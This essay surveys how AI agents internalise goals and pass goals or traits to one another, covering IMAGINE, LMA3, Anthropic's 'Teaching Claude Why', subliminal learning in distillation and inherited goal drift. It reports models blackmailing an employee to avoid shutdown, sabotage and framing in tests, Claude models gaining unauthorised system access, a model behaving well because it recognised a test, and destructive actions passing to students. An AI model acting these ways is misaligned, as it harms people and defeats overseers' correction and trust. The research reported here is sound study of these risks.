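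It seems safer to treat following a norm and enforcing it as separate decisions. A household robot can follow a family's food taboo without reprimanding a guest who breaks it. Vinitsky's agents couldn't make this distinction, because their designers rewarded them for punishing whatever the group punished.

Complying with a norm can also be wrong, as it was for the soldiers who killed prisoners because the others did. A soldier can refuse only if he has some commitment that doesn't depend on what his comrades do or expect. An agent that takes all its standards from the group has no such commitment, so its designers would have to give it some standards from another source.

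## Internalisation: when a transmitted goal becomes the learner's own

Designers can give an agent standards that don't depend on the people around it, but the agent may learn less than they intended. Suppose a family asks its household robot to keep nuts out of the food because Ella, the youngest child, is allergic. Three robots could learn different things from this request and still cook the same dinner on most days. The first omits nuts only when a parent is in the kitchen. The second has stored the rule and rejects any recipe that lists nuts, but it serves Ella a sauce from a jar labelled "satay" because the rule doesn't mention satay. The third acts to keep Ella safe, so it checks the ingredients on the jar.

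Internalisation means turning guidance from others into something the learner generates and applies without them. Four tests help to tell the robots apart:

| Test | A robot passes if it… | Passing counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour persist without the teacher? | leaves nuts out when nobody is in the kitchen | complying only while watched |
| Does it extend to new situations? | checks the satay | following the words of a rule from memory |
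| Does it generate new goals? | sets out to learn which local bakeries use nuts | doing only what others have asked for |
| Does it survive pressure against it? | keeps a guest's walnut cake away from Ella although he insists | a goal that gives way to any other |

The first test is awkward to run, because the tester has to observe the robot somehow to learn what it does unobserved. The last test should count only pressure that gives the robot no good reason to change. If a doctor finds that Ella has outgrown her allergy, for example, the robot should change its behaviour. None of the tests measures whether the goal is good, so a robot that had internalised a cruel rule could pass them all.

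### From talking with others to talking with oneself

Vygotsky thought that children internalise guidance largely through speech. Kovač and colleagues illustrate his account with counting, which children first do aloud with help from other people and later do silently and alone. The process has roughly three stages:

1. In guided activity, an adult helps with something the child can't quite manage alone, for example by pointing out what matters or suggesting a plan. Vygotsky called the range of such tasks the zone of proximal development.
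2. In private speech, the child gives itself similar help out loud.
3. In inner speech, the words become shorter and quieter until the child only thinks them.

On this account, the child builds an internal model of the helper and can then produce the help the helper would have given (Colas et al., 2022). Piaget had already noticed that children narrate what they are doing. Vygotsky saw that they also use this speech to plan, and that they talk to themselves more when a task is harder. Luria observed toddlers telling themselves what to do and then not doing it, which suggests that children can produce the words before the words guide their behaviour.

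Some evidence links speech to other abilities. Children who can say something like "at the left of the blue wall" find their way better in rooms where that description is useful, and adults do worse if they have to speak during the task. Neither finding is decisive, because the children who know the phrase may just be more advanced in general, and speaking may distract the adults for reasons unrelated to inner speech.

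Philosophers also disagree about what language contributes. Daniel Dennett suggested that exposure to language reorganises how the brain works, much like installing new software. Peter Carruthers thinks inner speech carries information between parts of the mind that otherwise couldn't share it. Andy Clark regards language as a tool that turns hard problems into ones the brain can already solve, without changing how the brain computes. An engineer could try to build a machine in which language plays any of these roles.

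### Agents that produce their own guidance

Colas and colleagues want to apply Vygotsky's account to autotelic agents, which generate, select and pursue their own goals. Such agents usually choose goals for their novelty, or because practising them brings quick improvement. But most of these goals are concrete, such as making the camera image match a target picture, and they rarely go beyond what the agent has already experienced. A child, by contrast, can hear about pirates and set out to be one. Colas and colleagues think that agents need language and culture to acquire goals as varied and abstract as a child's.

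They distinguish models that use language from models that produce it. An agent that people repeatedly ask to grasp red objects learns to attend to colour, and its network comes to represent "red", a category that people have drawn on a continuous range of colours. The agent can then often follow new combinations of familiar words. It still needs someone to speak to it, though, so Colas and colleagues don't count it as autonomous. To become autonomous, it has to produce for itself the kind of language it used to receive. They found four kinds of inner production in existing systems:

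| The agent produces | How this helps it |
|---|---|
| Captions of what it has just done | If it reached for the blue cup and took the red one, it can treat the attempt as a successful example of taking the red cup |
| Plans | One part of the agent breaks a task into short instructions, and another part carries them out |
| Explanations | In puzzles about which object is the odd one out, agents that also had to explain the answer learned causes and relations better |
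| Goals | The agent can aim for something it has never seen, by describing it |

The robot that learned to use an air fryer from spoken coaching is an example of the second kind, since it later produced the coach's instructions itself. An agent doesn't always have to produce the words as sentences. In the puzzles, producing explanations was an extra training exercise that helped by changing the network's internal representations.

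### IMAGINE and the goals nobody described

An example of the fourth kind is IMAGINE, an agent from *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020). It controls a hand in a flat simulated world. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types, such as dogs, cacti and sofas. The hand can move around, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. A scripted program, which the researchers call the social partner, acts as a caregiver. It never gives the agent an instruction or a reward.

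1. The agent chooses a sentence as its goal, such as "grasp red cat". Half of the time it picks one it has heard, and half of the time one it has made up.
2. The partner lays out the objects needed for that goal, plus some others, and the agent acts.
3. The partner describes what the agent has achieved, whether or not it was the goal. The agent adds these sentences to its list of known goals.
4. A reward function learns from the descriptions to judge whether a scene fits a sentence. Known sentences that the partner left out serve as examples of a poor fit.
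5. The agent uses this reward function to score its own behaviour, including its attempts at made-up goals, and improves its policy by reinforcement learning.

To make up a goal, the agent looks for two sentences that differ by one word. It treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable after hearing "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion". If it has also heard "grasp green tree", it can then form "grow green tree". The method also produces impossible goals, such as growing a lamp, and only about 45% of the imagined goals were achievable.

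The world allows 256 achievable goals, and the partner never mentioned some of them. On the goals the partner did describe, the agent succeeded 95% of the time in new scenes. On the goals it never described, agents that imagined goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. Giving agents random strings of words as goals didn't improve success on the undescribed goals, so the content of the imagined goals must have mattered. Agents given a perfect list of the missing goals did no better than agents that imagined goals by crude word-swapping, but a version that imagined many more impossible goals showed no significant gain.

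Whether imagination helped also depended on how the agent's network was built. IMAGINE processes each object separately with the same small network, so what it learns about one object carries over easily to another. With an ordinary network that took in the whole scene at once, success on undescribed goals was only 15% with imagination and 17% without. An agent apparently has to generalise fairly well before it can benefit from goals it invents.

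The task of growing plants shows most clearly what imagination added. Animals in this world grow if the agent brings them food or water, but plants need water. The partner described animals growing but never said that plants could grow. When the researchers first tested the agent on growing plants, it brought food as often as water, a sensible guess from its experience with animals. After it started setting itself such goals, it brought water more and more often, although nobody had told it to. Its reward function could already detect a grown plant, so the agent earned a reward only when it had brought water, and its policy slowly adapted.

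The agent also managed with little help. When the partner described only the first 10% of episodes, imaginative agents still did better on undescribed goals than unimaginative agents whose partner was always present. When the same amount of description was spread over the whole of training, they only matched the unimaginative agents. These comparisons rest on five training runs each. As with children, concentrating attention early seems to help more than spreading it out.

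IMAGINE's creativity has narrow limits. The agent received a list of objects with their colours and positions, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. It can imagine new goals only by swapping words it has heard, so if its partner talks about grasping and growing, it will never think of arranging objects in a row. In their 2022 article, Colas and colleagues describe this reliance on the partner's language as a way in which culture passes to the agent implicitly, since imagined goals reuse the partner's categories and interests. Within those limits, the agent did go further than its partner. It tried to make furniture grow by bringing it supplies, which the researchers compare to a child feeding a doll.

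### Borrowing a culture from a language model

A scripted partner with a small grammar can represent only a little of a culture. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) replaced that partner with a language model, which they treat as an imperfect model of what people pass on to each other. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-only world. The language model describes the goals the agent has reached, suggests new ones that combine things the agent can already do, and supplies a reward function for each. The agent learned a wide range of skills without anyone writing a list of goals or deciding their order.

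Whether LMA3 has internalised anything depends on whether its language model counts as part of the agent. If it does, the agent invents and judges its own goals, but if the language model is a teacher, the agent never stops relying on it. IMAGINE is easier to classify because it learned its reward function from its partner's descriptions and could then use that function without the partner.

An agent that relies on a language model can also pick up falsehoods and stereotypes and act on them, as Colas and colleagues warned in 2022. Oudeyer (2025), in *Generative AI as cultural transmission technology*, adds that such models amplify what they have absorbed because so many people read what they produce. Attempts to correct a bias can misfire too. Oudeyer describes an image generator that its makers had steered towards showing diverse groups of people. When someone asked for a picture of the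 Nazi army, it produced soldiers who included women and people of various skin colours. Like the robot with the stored rule about nuts, the system misapplied a rule, though too widely rather than too narrowly.

Culture also narrows the search for new ideas. This helps a robot find a knife, since knives are usually in kitchens. But Colas and colleagues point out that astronomers took much longer to accept that the Earth goes round the Sun because their culture favoured the opposite view. They therefore want agents to test what they have been taught by experimenting, as children learn to do, and to revise their cultural model to fit the results. IMAGINE's discovery about plants is a small example. It is much harder to see what experiment would correct a stereotype about people, especially if people have adjusted their behaviour to it.

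Learning from people also requires an agent that people can teach. Olivier Sigaud and colleagues drew up a checklist of properties such an agent would need, based on how children learn and how teachers interact with them. Colas and colleagues stress that it should accept goals in several forms, such as a sentence or a picture, and at different levels of abstraction. It could then use what it learned pursuing one kind of goal to get better at another.

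Kovač and colleagues built the SocialAI School, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent meets scripted partners, to test some of the social abilities involved. The agent can be either a reinforcement learning agent or a language model. One experiment tests whether an agent that has learned to use a partner's pointing gesture can still use it in a new context. In another, the agent learns one role in a joint task and then takes over its partner's role, which should be difficult if it has learned only its own moves. A third tests whether giving the agent easier versions of a task first helps. These experiments bear more on the first two tests of internalisation than on the other two.

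### Teaching Claude why

Language models raise the same questions in a less clear-cut form, because they have no explicit goal-setting component like IMAGINE's. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes in detail the values it wants its language model Claude to have, and acknowledges that the model's behaviour may not always match them.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its models and those of other companies sometimes failed badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles an organisation's email and has the goal of serving American interests learns from the messages that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models often threatened to expose the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think this happened mainly because Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations,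 while these models were acting on their own with tools. Without relevant training, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from text about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Next, they had a model write the example answers under extra instructions to think about honesty, rules and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in the examples again behaved well but now tended to explain why, and the misbehaviour rate dropped to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this data, it dropped to about 1%.

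In the next dataset, the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI. The user describes a hard choice, for instance one in which breaking a rule would help achieve something worthwhile, and the model gives advice. Training on these conversations brought the rate down about as far as the previous dataset had, with one 28th of the data. This depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each answer before training to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

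Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Direct training can therefore make matters worse in one respect, since it removes the misbehaviour that would have revealed the problem in testing but leaves most of the problem in place.

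The comparison between the two sets of well-behaved examples supports the conclusion that reasons made the difference, but does not establish it, because the instructions for the better answers also asked for openness and respect for human decisions. Training on well-behaved examples reduced misbehaviour further when the researchers put a prompt urging ruthlessness in front of the examples. This effect looks more like practice in resisting pressure than learning the reasons for good behaviour.

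The team also trained models on texts with no examples to copy, including documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many narrated a character's thoughts during ordinary difficult conversations. Together, the documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories mattered, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

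A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled its content better also resorted to blackmail less, and they conclude that the models had partly internalised it. The correlation is limited evidence for this because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

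Two other findings suggest that the values hadn't fully become the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI had a name other than Claude. After the training on documents, models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, just as a person would if they could describe a friend's values accurately but hadn't adopted them. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

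### Behaviour when it counts

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious method generalised badly and some others did much better, mainly on fictional tests of older models. Lindsey was writing seven months later about training in general, after newer models had caused real incidents.

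At the end of July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its own tests. The testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards, and in the three incidents Anthropic reported, the models could reach the internet only because someone had made a mistake. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently weren't enough to prevent this behaviour.

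Even a perfect test score can mislead. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on how to study the insides of language models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests but had realised that it was being tested. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, its rate of misbehaviour rose to 8%. The model still behaved well in most cases, but the increase resembles the case of the robot that leaves out nuts only when a parent is in the kitchen. Training on similar dilemmas may have helped the model recognise the tests, but this is a guess.

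The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a higher standard in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), where an AI's motivations have to prevent it from going rogue even when it could succeed. Testers can hardly give a model a real opportunity to go rogue successfully, and a simulated one works only if the model believes it is real.

### Which systems pass

The evidence for the systems discussed so far is uneven:

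| System | Persists without the teacher | Extends to new situations | Generates new goals | Survives pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent | Yes, it repeats the route | Yes, to new landscapes | No | No, a bad guide leads it astray |
| Air-fryer robot after coaching | Yes | Not tested | No, only plans for tasks people set | Not tested |
| IMAGINE | Yes | Yes, for most undescribed goals | Yes | Not tested |
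| LMA3 | The language model never leaves | Unclear | Yes, with the language model | Not tested |
| Claude trained on cases like the test | Doubtful, since Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests | Poorly | Not tested | In similar fictional dilemmas |
| Claude trained on advice, documents and stories | Partly | Yes, with gaps | Not tested | In fictional dilemmas, but not reliably in real ones |

The last row is qualified with "partly" because Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. Whether an agent keeps its goals when later training or a long task pulls the other way is a separate question of goal drift. In its August 2026 work on AI agents that devise alignment training, Anthropic didn't test whether the gains last through extensive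 training on other tasks.

IMAGINE does best on the first three tests, but its situation was easy. Nothing in its world rewarded it for giving up a goal, and its goals couldn't hurt anyone.

In some ways, the blackmailing model had internalised a goal better than any system in the table. Its instructions were to serve American interests. It reasoned that it couldn't do so after a shutdown, made its own survival a new goal, and in some cases resorted to blackmail after noting that this was ethically doubtful. It thus generated a goal and held to it under pressure. The first test doesn't apply, because the original goal stayed in its instructions throughout. An assistant that passed every test for every goal would therefore be faulty. Its makers presumably want it to internalise a few standards firmly and to hold the goals that users give it much more loosely.

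### Whether "own" adds anything

A sceptic might say that the four tests don't need the idea of a learner's "own" goals. Each test changes something about the situation, such as who is present or what is in the jar, and checks whether the behaviour carries over. Machine learning researchers already call this generalisation. On this view, talk of an agent's own goals adds no prediction and encourages people to imagine someone inside the agent who wants things.

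The sceptic seems to be right about the first two tests, but the case of the plants is harder to describe that way. IMAGINE's policy had already generalised from animals to plants, but poorly. It improved because the agent made growing plants a goal, tried it, and had a standard of success it could apply without the partner. Agents that had heard the same kinds of description but didn't set themselves new goals remained at 51%. DeepMind's agent generalised well to new landscapes, but it seems to have had no standard apart from the bot's route, and it kept following a bad guide despite repeated penalties.

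The sceptic can answer that the standard itself generalised, since IMAGINE's reward function had learned from animals to recognise growth. That is true, and it means that whether an agent has its own goals depends only on which part of the system generalises and whether that part can correct the rest. This matters in practice because an agent with such a part can keep improving after the teacher has left, while one without it can at best stay as good as it was. It doesn't tell us whether the agent is conscious.

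In IMAGINE, the part in question can be identified because the researchers built it. Nobody has yet identified a comparable part in Claude. Researchers can study its behaviour and the reasons it writes down, but Lindsey reports that the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. For language models, it is therefore safer for now to say, as the sceptic does, that some kinds of training generalise better than others, and that it is unclear whether this is because the model has a goal of its own.

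## How goals and traits pass from one AI system to another

Nobody can yet identify the part of a language model that holds a goal, so it is hard to tell whether one model has acquired a goal from another. The question comes up often because AI systems now learn from each other in several ways. Developers train new models on text that older models wrote, which changes the new model's network. An agent may also take over a half-finished job and read a record of its predecessor's work, which becomes part of the agent's input but doesn't change its network. Agents that work side by side also read each other's messages.

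Suppose an agent running an investment fund buys coal shares, and a second agent that learned from it does the same. The second agent may have picked up the goal of making money or just the habit of buying coal. If coal becomes unprofitable and the second agent sells, that is evidence for the goal. But most models running a fund would try to make money anyway, so to show that the goal came from the first agent, we would also need a comparison agent that had the same experience without the first agent's goal. Experiments rarely include both a change in circumstances and a comparison agent.

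### Owls in the numbers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of large models. It works like behavioural cloning, with text in place of movements. The teacher answers many prompts, and training adjusts the student to make those answers more probable. Developers often filter the answers before training, assuming that a student can't learn what the filter has removed.

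Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that it sometimes can. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers told a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked it to continue lists of numbers, and it replied with more numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. A filter threw out every reply that broke a strict format, so no words got through. This removed 23% to 38% of the replies, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
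4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers. This was the student, and it never received the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

Student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. These figures come from *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a Nature Asia press release about the version of the work published in *Nature* that April. Preferences also passed through computer code and through written reasoning about maths problems. When earlier training had made a teacher broadly harmful, its student also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

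Cloud and colleagues checked whether the numbers contained some faint reference to owls that the filter had missed. They read through examples and asked other language models to detect the trait, but found no sign of it. Stronger evidence against a hidden reference is that the numbers affect only some students. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student, but not a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the numbers had a meaning, any capable model should be able to learn it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because both were developed from the same earlier network. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* version, limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". More recently, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*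 (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start as the same network, and a small training step gives the teacher a trait. If the student then takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any inputs, it cannot move away from the trait and will usually move towards it.

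A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Its number output is *a* + *b*, its preference for owls is *a*, and both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student trains only to match that number output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student's preference for owls rises from 0 to 0.5. In a different network, the preference for owls might depend on a third weight, and training on the same numbers would leave the student's preference at 0.

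The theorem guarantees a direction but no minimum size, and it covers only one small step. In the toy network, the effect would vanish if the numbers didn't depend on *a*. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a real student ends up talking about owls.

### What the student picks up

A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers called activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations mainly in one direction, and that training on the teacher's filtered numbers shifts the student's activations in much the same direction. When they cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the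 preference disappeared.

This helped the researchers predict which preferences would pass from teacher to student. For 16 animals, they added the teacher's shift directly to an untrained model and asked about its favourite animal. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the shift didn't change the answers, and students trained on the teacher's numbers didn't pick up those preferences either. The same finding also suggests why transfer between models is difficult. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, so a shift that helps one model predict the teacher's numbers may not help another.

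The student doesn't always end up with exactly the teacher's preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, October 2026) compared 30 possible answers at a time, such as 30 colours, and measured how much training had multiplied the probability of each. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green" by a larger factor than "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher and setting, some other answer, often a closely related one, rose by a larger factor than the teacher's own.

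That figure understates how specific the transfer is. If the teacher's favourite had no advantage, it would gain the most in one case out of 30, or about 3%, but it did so in about 25%. Students therefore tended to pick up the teacher's own trait, along with related ones. Early in training, they shifted towards a whole group of related answers, and later they became more specific.

The content of the training text seems to matter little. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences, and a strict check removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it.

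Naming a favourite animal doesn't show that a student has a goal, since none of these students had an opportunity to do anything for owls or dolphins. One experiment, in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), went beyond answers to questions by connecting students to an image generator that uses a language model to interpret its prompts. The generator then drew the student's favourite animal more often, though preferences for a colour or a style didn't carry over to the pictures. The change therefore affects more than one kind of output, but drawing more cats doesn't require a goal either.

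### Is it an artefact of cheap training?

Most experiments with openly available models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to retrain a large network. A network's weights form large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original table *W*₀ alone and learns a correction to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* is a tall table with *r* columns, *A* is a wide table with *r* rows, and α scales the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank *r* = 8 adjusts 2 × 8 × 4,000 = 64,000.

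In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect comes from LoRA. In their tests with Qwen2.5, preferences passed best at an intermediate rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for owls, and didn't pass at all with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the short opening instruction that Qwen normally receives, which includes its name. Students trained with this instruction on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of their answers, compared with about 13% without the instruction and 9% for the untrained model. For cats and eagles, applying the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" produced most of the effect.

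Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training, but they treat the low rank as part of the mechanism rather than a flaw in the experiments. A low-rank update has little capacity to memorise which numbers the teacher tends to produce, so a general shift in one direction may be the easiest way to imitate the teacher.

The failure with full fine-tuning also depends on the amount of data. Both teams used about 10,000 examples, but full fine-tuning can also pass on a preference with hundreds of thousands of number sequences and a suitable learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The word "artefact" therefore seems too strong, though the sensitivity to context remains. The *Nature* version doesn't answer this challenge because it came out two months earlier. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues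 couldn't check whether those results depend on low-rank training because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### An agent that learned to delete

A preference for an animal reveals little about what an agent will do. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) therefore trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which it took actions such as deleting files and closing accounts. They then had it write 400 plans for harmless jobs, such as recording a test result in a log. They removed every plan that matched any of 25 patterns for words such as "delete" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest. They tested the student on 100 tasks that could involve deletion but didn't require it, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

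The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from the teacher's style rather than a preference for deleting. The teacher had learned to write a single short command instead of a longer plan, and a student that copies this style acts before finding out more. To separate the two effects, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks, with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

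In a more realistic test, the agents could look things up before acting, and their actions had consequences in a simulated system:

| Agent | Episodes that ended with something irreversibly destroyed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher trained on reversible actions | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher trained to delete | 33.9% |

The comparison with the second student suggests that the preference itself passed from teacher to student, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the rate in the first test ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on a Llama teacher's plans, and its rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. This experiment had no matching control, so the short style could explain the increase.

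Two further results suggest that the students had acquired a default for unclear cases rather than a goal of getting rid of things. They almost always complied when the instructions forbade destruction, whereas an agent with that goal would have had a reason to look for ways around the ban. And when a teacher had learned to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, its students didn't inherit the rule, though that teacher had learned it less firmly.

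It is also unclear how the preference got past the filter. The remaining plans involved slightly milder actions than the control teacher's plans, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious. The filtering itself may have revealed information about the preference, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the plans from the teacher trained to delete but almost none from the control teachers. Each surviving plan is harmless, but which jobs are missing depends on where the teacher planned to delete something, and someone checking the plans one at a time would not notice this. This can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter removed little and the preference still passed.

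### Taking over another agent's work

An agent that takes over a job can be influenced by its predecessor without any training. Menon, Saebo and colleagues studied this in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), using agents that run a fictional investment fund. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, tells them to maximise profit. Each stock serves either profit or low emissions, never both. The agents also receive messages urging them to protect the environment, such as emails from worried stakeholders.

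Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. The researchers measure it as

*GD* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*)/*T*

where *S* is the money in stocks that serve the original goal, *M* is the money in stocks that serve the rival goal, and *T* is the total budget. An agent with $70 million in profitable stocks and $30 million in low-emission ones has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The score is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if none does.

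GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted under this pressure. Seven models and variants from 2025 showed practically no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave the 2025 models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps, and let them continue it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting and generally moved further from profit. Versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason in writing before they act usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

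The pressure alone can't explain the drift, because the same models withstood 30 steps of the same pressure when they worked from the start. But an agent that inherits another's record doesn't necessarily adopt its goal. It also inherits the stocks, so it scores as drifting even if it does nothing. Qwen and Gemini, however, made the drift worse.

In another test, the system prompt told the agents to minimise emissions at first and to switch to profit after a certain threshold. GPT-4o-mini handled the first 32 steps and ten steps after the switch, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models put each new budget into profitable stocks but kept the old low-emission ones, although the instructions required them to use the entire budget for the current goal. Since their new decisions served the right goal, they seem to have inherited mainly their predecessor's stocks rather than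 its goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its drift down to zero within ten steps.

An agent's record of its own actions can influence it in the same way. The researchers had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch goals. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did too.

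How strictly a model obeys the system prompt is a poor guide to whether it will inherit drift. Menon and colleagues tested this by putting profit in the system prompt and asking for low emissions in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, as would be expected if strict obedience went with resistance to drift. But Qwen3, which drifted easily, followed it next most often, and the Gemini models mostly followed the user, although the reasoning version had resisted drift better than Qwen3.

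Whether an agent inherits drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from an agent that had drifted from its instructions, only Qwen3 kept drifting noticeably. Recovery may have been easier here because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

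These results come from ten runs per condition in the trading simulation and five in the emergency room simulation. In the main trading test, every run continued the same record from GPT-4o-mini, so the runs show how much the newer models vary but not how much the results depend on that record. A predecessor that gave weaker reasons for its choices, or had drifted less, might have had less influence.

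An agent may also drift towards something it already favours. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow and added comments to the code that argued against it. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth of 12 tasks, although the same model had recovered well in the trading simulation. It resisted much better when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. An agent that turns to low-emission stocks after reading its predecessor's record may similarly have had some preference for them already. Researchers could test this by comparing its response to that record with its response to an equally long one that drifts the other way.

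### Reading other agents' answers

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how far agents' stated values follow those of the agents around them. They covered 56 values from a well-known psychological survey, with ten yes-or-no questions for each. An agent reads the answers of five others before giving its own, and a language model scores how strongly each answer endorses the value, from 0 to 10. The researchers prompt some of the five to take an extreme position, and then fit a line:

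*y* = β*x* + *c*

Here *x* is the average score of the answers the agent reads and *y* is its own score. The slope β measures the agent's susceptibility. With β = 0.6, the agent's score rises by 1.2 points when the average rises by 2.

The average slope ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. It also varied by value. Qwen3-8B's answers hardly moved on true friendship or self-discipline, but followed the other agents' answers closely on preserving one's public image. Agents were more susceptible to answers that differed in content than to nearly identical answers with the same average score, perhaps because varied answers look more like independent opinions.

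A small difference in susceptibility compounds when influence passes through several layers of agents, each of which reads only the layer before. If every layer passes on a fraction β of a shift, β⁵ remains after five layers. That is 90% for β = 0.98, about 7% for β = 0.59, and less than 0.2% for β = 0.28. Liu and colleagues tested three values with these slopes (β) in layers of five agents. The shift persisted for the value with the highest slope and quickly died out for the one with the lowest.

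The agents in these tests can still see the other answers when they give their own. A high slope therefore shows that they go along with the group at that moment, but not that they would keep the value after the messages disappeared, or act on it.

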